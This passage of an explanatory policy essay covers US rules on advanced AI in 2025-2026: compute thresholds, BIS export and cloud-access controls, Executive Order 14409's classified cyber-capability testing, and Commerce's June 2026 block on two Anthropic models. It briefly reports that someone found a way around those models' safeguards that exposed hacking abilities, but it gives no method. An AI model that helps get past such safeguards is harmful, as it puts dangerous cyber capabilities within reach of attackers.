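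GAO disagreed on 12 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treated the two parts of the press release separately. The planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review. But the decision not to enforce was already in force, applied to everyone and required no further procedure. It freed exporters from licensing and reporting duties that were still legally in effect. GAO concluded that this policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it.

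GAO's decision meant that Congress could have passed a resolution to cancel the non-enforcement policy, but the decision did not itself restore enforcement or order anyone to apply for a licence. GAO's reasoning also makes it harder for an agency to avoid congressional review by leaving a regulation in place and announcing that it will not be enforced.

Under the written regulations, anyone sending the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations abroad after 15 May 2025 might have needed a licence, even though BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the requirement. Some of the chip provisions repeated or reinforced older BIS guidance, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear whether those provisions were still valid.

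### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The new rule removed the control on model weights (4E091), the worldwide licence requirement for chips, and several licence exceptions. BIS wrote that the old rule had "never been enforced", so the control on weights had never operated in practice.

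Two parts survived, both concerning chips. Morrison Foerster identified them as:

- the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which lets private companies receive controlled chips and related technology for developing, making or storing such products, as long as neither the company nor the final customer is from China or another embargoed place;
- the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, under which American export law can cover a chip made abroad with American technology wherever it is going.

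BIS also restored the older, narrower licence requirements for chips and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it saw a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies in these five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The November rule was mainly meant to control cloud computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent them in another country. The rule ended this option. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

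### A limit on capacity

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit also covers a centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS decides applications case by case.

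Unlike the 10^26 threshold, this one limits capacity: the computing power that a data centre makes available, whatever the customer does with it.

The two can be compared with a little arithmetic, which is an original calculation and not a BIS figure. At 16,000 TPP per chip, the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100-class chips

At 40% utilisation, 750 chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Reaching 10^26 would take them 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or between ten and eleven years. The same method gives these figures for earlier limits:

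| Limit | H100-class chips | Time to 10^26 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, cluster reporting | 100,000 | 29 days |
| January 2025 rule, country quota | about 49,000 | 59 days |
| January 2025 rule, yearly licence-free amount per buyer | about 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| November 2026 rule, service to listed companies | 750 | 10.6 years |

So the new limit is far too low to be a substitute for 10^26, though it would still allow serious work. At the same utilisation, 750 chips could in a little over four months do as much computation as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But BIS also wanted to limit the running of advanced models, which a training threshold doesn't restrict.

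Under the 2023 order's interim test, a Chinese company could have rented 25,000 H100s without a report. Those chips add up to about 400,000,000 TPP, more than 30 times the new limit, so supplying them for that purpose now requires a licence.

Capacity is also easier for a data-centre operator to check, because the operator knows how many chips each customer rents but may not know how many operations went into a particular model. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, removes some of that advantage, since the operator has to know what the customer is doing. Operators must also work out who ultimately owns each customer and whether to count several sites together. Morrison Foerster explained that BIS counts data centres as one system if they share resources and balance their workloads. A customer might therefore stay under the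 limit by renting smaller amounts at unconnected sites, though it would then be hard to use all the chips for one large training run.

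## From revocation to tests of capability, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. TechTarget attributes the revocation to an AI order that Trump signed three days later, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly attributes it to Executive Order 14148.

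### What the revocation ended

The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect reports on models above 10^26 operations, along with Commerce's duty to keep the threshold up to date. It did not undo what agencies had done under other laws. BIS kept its survey powers under the Defense Production Act, and the AI Diffusion Rule remained in place. The AI Safety Institute also continued, and Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, under voluntary agreements that had no compute threshold.

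In Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. He told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance", and gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He did not replace the old reporting duty with a new one.

The White House said Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. Trump also wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias", a complaint aimed mainly at parts of the 2023 order unrelated to compute, such as those on civil rights.

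The argument that the reporting duties were burdensome is weak. Companies needed no permission to train or release a model, and BIS had expected its quarterly reports to involve little work. The administration had better reason to worry that reporting might lead to restrictions, since a government that collects alarming test results will feel pressure to act on them. Samuel Hammond had predicted in 2023 that officials would block a model that failed its tests. In June 2026, Trump's own Commerce Department forced two models offline with no reporting rule in place.

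### The AI Action Plan and international bodies

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan criticises AI governance efforts by international bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, many of which had proposed rules or principles for AI. It says too many of these efforts favour "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs US diplomats to stay in these bodies and "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

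Vice President JD Vance had already taken this line at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, went further at the UN Security Council, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI.

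"Hostility" is a fair word for Kratsios's speech but too broad for the policy as a whole, because the action plan depends heavily on other countries' cooperation. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* describes proposals for tighter export controls on the components of chip-making equipment and closer coordination of AI controls with allies. The plan also calls for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons and hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

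The cooperation was mostly on American terms, though. While the administration objected to international bodies setting rules for American companies, it wanted allies to adopt US export controls and suggested tariffs, among other tools, against those that supplied what American companies were barred from supplying.

After revoking the compute threshold, the administration still wanted models tested for dangerous capabilities. Its AI Action Plan asked CAISI to work with developers on evaluating advanced models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also asked the centre to examine Chinese models, particularly for censorship and Communist Party narratives, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

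### Executive Order 14409

That interest became more urgent in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* calls Mythos a major reason for the government's discussions. Officials drafted an order that would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access to their models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he worried that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

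Trump signed a softer version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, a White House adviser, with securing the shorter 30-day window and keeping the scheme voluntary.

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to write classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes each designation after consulting other officials. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities or set a numerical threshold.

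A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The partners might include banks, hospitals or utilities that need to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before *public* release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's window would open on 1 September, two months before public release.

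Trump also specified that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the limit does not rule out the government blocking a release. Commerce used one of those existing powers ten days later.

### How the new test compares with a compute trigger

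Developers find out much later whether they are covered under a capability test than under a compute threshold, because the NSA needs a working model to test. Anyone planning a training run can calculate beforehand whether it will pass 10^26 operations. In the earlier example of a run under BIS's 2024 proposal, the government would have had notice more than five months before training ended. The order does allow a developer to ask about a model still under development, but it sets no deadline for an answer, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted. Testing a nearly finished model reveals more about the product that people will use, but it leaves the government little time to prepare.

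Outsiders can estimate training compute, and a regulator can compare a developer's figure with its chips and records, but outsiders can't check a classified designation. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate", and Wilson Sonsini's lawyers expect they will have little ability to challenge the result. James Sanders, one of several researchers who annotated the order in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called the secrecy unusual. Evaluators often hide their questions, which stops developers from training models to pass, but they routinely publish their methods and results. Sanders thought a classified process would give officials more freedom to choose which models to cover and would require more trust in their choices. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri noted that the order has no procedure for settling a dispute over a designation.

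A cyber test can catch a model that becomes dangerous through efficient training or distillation, which a fixed compute threshold would miss. But it does not cover other dangers. Biden's order also named biological weapons and evasion of human control, and its reporting duty applied regardless of what a model could do. Sanders noted that the 2026 order leaves out biological risk. It also leaves out models used only inside a company, for example to speed up its own research, and he warned that this could encourage companies to keep more models in-house. The 2023 duty began with planned training, so a company could not avoid it by never releasing the model.

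A voluntary scheme also doesn't cover developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with overly narrow criteria and reviews too short to find the risks. Chilukuri thought the arrangement could work for a time, but found it untenable to leave national security to "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies".

### The June 2026 block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

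On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter saying it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

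*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method allegedly let users access dangerous hacking abilities, including writing working attacks on previously unknown flaws.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

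Lutnick did not rely on Executive Order 14409. He used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence, and cited two authorities:

- section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

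The second rule fits the letter badly because it concerns military intelligence in a handful of countries, while the letter restricts even an accountant in Canada. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

It is doubtful that using a model online is an export, which is a deeper problem for both authorities. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters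 thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce's best reply may be that online access might transfer some of the technology indirectly, because a foreign company could train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations don't treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A similar possibility seems a poor reason to treat a chatbot's answers as one.

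ECCN 4E091, an export category for model weights, was still in the regulations in June 2026, although the same essay suggests that Commerce could not use it because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The category would not have helped Lutnick much because it did not restrict online use.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the block a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Commerce named a legal basis for the block, but it looks shaky, at least for a worldwide ban on online use.

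The episode also gave developers good reason to volunteer, even if the order contains no penalty for refusing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed a review by other departments. Asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

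Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process. The 2023 order was less intrusive and more predictable in that it asked every company above a published compute threshold for information, whereas Lutnick restricted two named products by private letter.

### The August guidelines and open models

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it with AI companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Ramkumar's sources expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not to SpaceX or Meta.

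Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national-security risk, so a company could reasonably disagree with the White House about whether its model was covered.

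The exemption for open models is the largest difference from the 2023 reporting duty, which applied whether or not a developer planned to publish the weights. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties. Those differences are real, but they seem a better reason to test open models before release than to exempt them. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An American developer could lend the NSA an unreleased open model for 30 days as easily as a closed one.

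Foreign competition strengthens the case for the exemption. China's leading developers publish powerful models and have no reason to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reviewing only American open models might delay them while users downloaded Chinese ones. However, officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

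CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### Where 10^26 survives

The 10^26 threshold still has legal force in the states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or started training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard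 Blumenthal also used 10^26 in their proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would require federal testing before deployment. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 he sent Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the forerunners of Executive Order 14409. That order does not address pre-emption, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, but Congress can override state laws. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that OpenAI wanted a single federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic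 opposed pre-emption unless the federal law was at least as strong. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws without adopting a compute threshold of its own, 10^26 would lose most of its remaining force in American law.
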